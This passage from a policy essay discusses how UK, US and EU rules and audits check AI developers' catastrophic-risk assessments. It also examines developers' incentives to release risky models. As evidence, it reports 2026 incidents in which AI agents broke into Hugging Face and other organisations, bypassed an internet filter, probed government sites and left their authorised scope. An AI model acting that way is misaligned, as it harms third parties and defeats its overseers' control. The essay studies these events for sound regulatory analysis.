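Financial authorities do have one legal route to technology companies. The Treasury can designate an AI or cloud provider as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. The Treasury had not designated any companies by April 2026. Even a designated company would answer to these regulators for disruption to its services, not for the danger that its model helps someone build a weapon.

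### Developers assess risks that others bear

The compliance objection is in one respect more serious for AI than for climate, because when a developer underestimates a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on other people, whereas a bank that underestimates its flood losses will bear much of the loss itself.

Suppose an invented developer would earn an extra £200 million by releasing a model now instead of in six months, and that the early release has a 1% chance of causing £50 billion of harm. The expected harm is £500 million, so for everyone taken together the early release is a bad bargain:

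£200 million − £500 million = −£300 million.

But if the courts would make the developer pay for only a tenth of the harm, the sum looks quite different to its directors:

£200 million − £50 million = £150 million.

An AI developer that won't bear the losses its model causes could know the risk exactly and still gain by releasing the model. A better estimate helps a bank that wants to avoid losses, but it may not change the developer's decision. Reputation, the threat of stricter laws and the consciences of the developer's staff all discourage release, but none of them depends on the estimate being precise.

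The American laws create their own problem by giving developers a reason to promise as little as possible, since California can fine them for breaking their frameworks. A developer can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for this, since a lone pause might only hand the lead to a less careful company. But it means that a framework constrains a developer only weakly when competition is strongest.

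The EU Code deals with this better, because signatories must state beforehand which safeguards each tier of capability would require. For each model, they must also tell the AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold. They must supply at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials see some of the raw evidence. However, signatories still choose the tiers and judge whether the risk is acceptable.

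### What an outside check can find

The simplest check is to read the frameworks. In *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares developers' documents with the measures in the EU Code. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Such a comparison can reveal a missing step, but not whether a company follows the steps it has written down.

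The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers comply with their own frameworks. Illinois's audits are meant to fill that gap. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from tying payment to the result. Auditors see the unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied, and the public gets a redacted copy.

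An auditor could catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it. But the audit covers compliance and internal controls, so a developer with low standards and good records could pass. Michael Power saw the same weakness in British auditing. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a demanding one.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before a model's release would be effective, and 62–87% said the same of independent audits before release. Illinois's audits are annual, so a developer could release a model and replace it between audits. The survey therefore supports something closer to METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which tested a particular model.

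The Code offers outsiders who test a released model more protection than METR had from OpenAI. A signatory normally can't delay publication of these testers' findings by more than 30 business days.

### What stopped training in 2026

Whether assessments matter depends on what developers do when the results are unwelcome, as they were in several cases in 2026. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments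 for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, this time pausing all other training, testing and operation with tools for its most capable models. Two news reports attribute the pause to events that had already happened. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that bypassed an internet filter during training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to earlier incidents involving American government websites.

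Tests and thresholds also led OpenAI to restrict one model and shelve the release of another. In August the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It later released Astra but kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. In September it shelved the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

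The compliance objection is too strong if it means that assessments never change anything, since a company that shelves its next model gives up money. But none of these decisions is known to have followed from an estimate of the probability or cost of a catastrophe. Scenarios may have helped less directly, because defining a "critical" level of hacking ability requires imagining what a model with that ability could do. This is closer to a narrative scenario tied to a commitment than to an estimate of losses.

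The cases are weaker evidence of whether legal requirements work. The break-ins were public and embarrassing, which gave the companies reasons to act even without a law. Outsiders also hear about bad test results that stopped a release, but seldom about those a company accepted.

California's reporting rules might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. A "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody qualifies only if it involves this kind of deception, which lawyers could dispute at length. Near misses changed developers' decisions in 2026, so a reporting rule that leaves many of them out will miss some of the most useful evidence.

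### Should the law demand figures?

The best argument for figures is that words hide disagreement. Under the EU Code, two developers could send the AI Office identical reports that a catastrophe is "unlikely" and its impact "high". If one means a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of €10 billion of damage and the other means 1 in 20, their expected losses are €10 million and €500 million a year. Figures also make it easier to enforce the American bans on misleading statements, because it is hard to prove that "unlikely" was false, and they would help regulators judge whether a safeguard is enough.

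However, a required number would often have little evidence behind it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for systemic risk as still in development. Developers would also have an incentive to choose the risk model that gives the lowest figure, as banks would if their capital depended on their own climate estimates. SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a low estimate would be hard to punish when experts disagree by a factor of 200.

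Developers and regulators mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI classified Astra by what it could do rather than by how likely it was to cause a disaster, and the Code also defines its tiers mainly by capability. Capability is easier to test than likelihood, but it does not show how much risk comes with each level.

A sensible requirement would separate what developers can measure from what they can only guess. They can measure how often a model leaves its authorised scope, or how much more often novices succeed at a task with its help, and the law could reasonably require those figures, with ranges and the scoring rules used. For the probability of a catastrophe, regulators would learn more from several experts' separate estimates and reasons than from one official number. Developers should also have to state beforehand which test results would stop a release. If a company has promised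 to hold back any model that leaves its authorised scope in more than 1% of test runs, an auditor can check whether it kept that promise without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.
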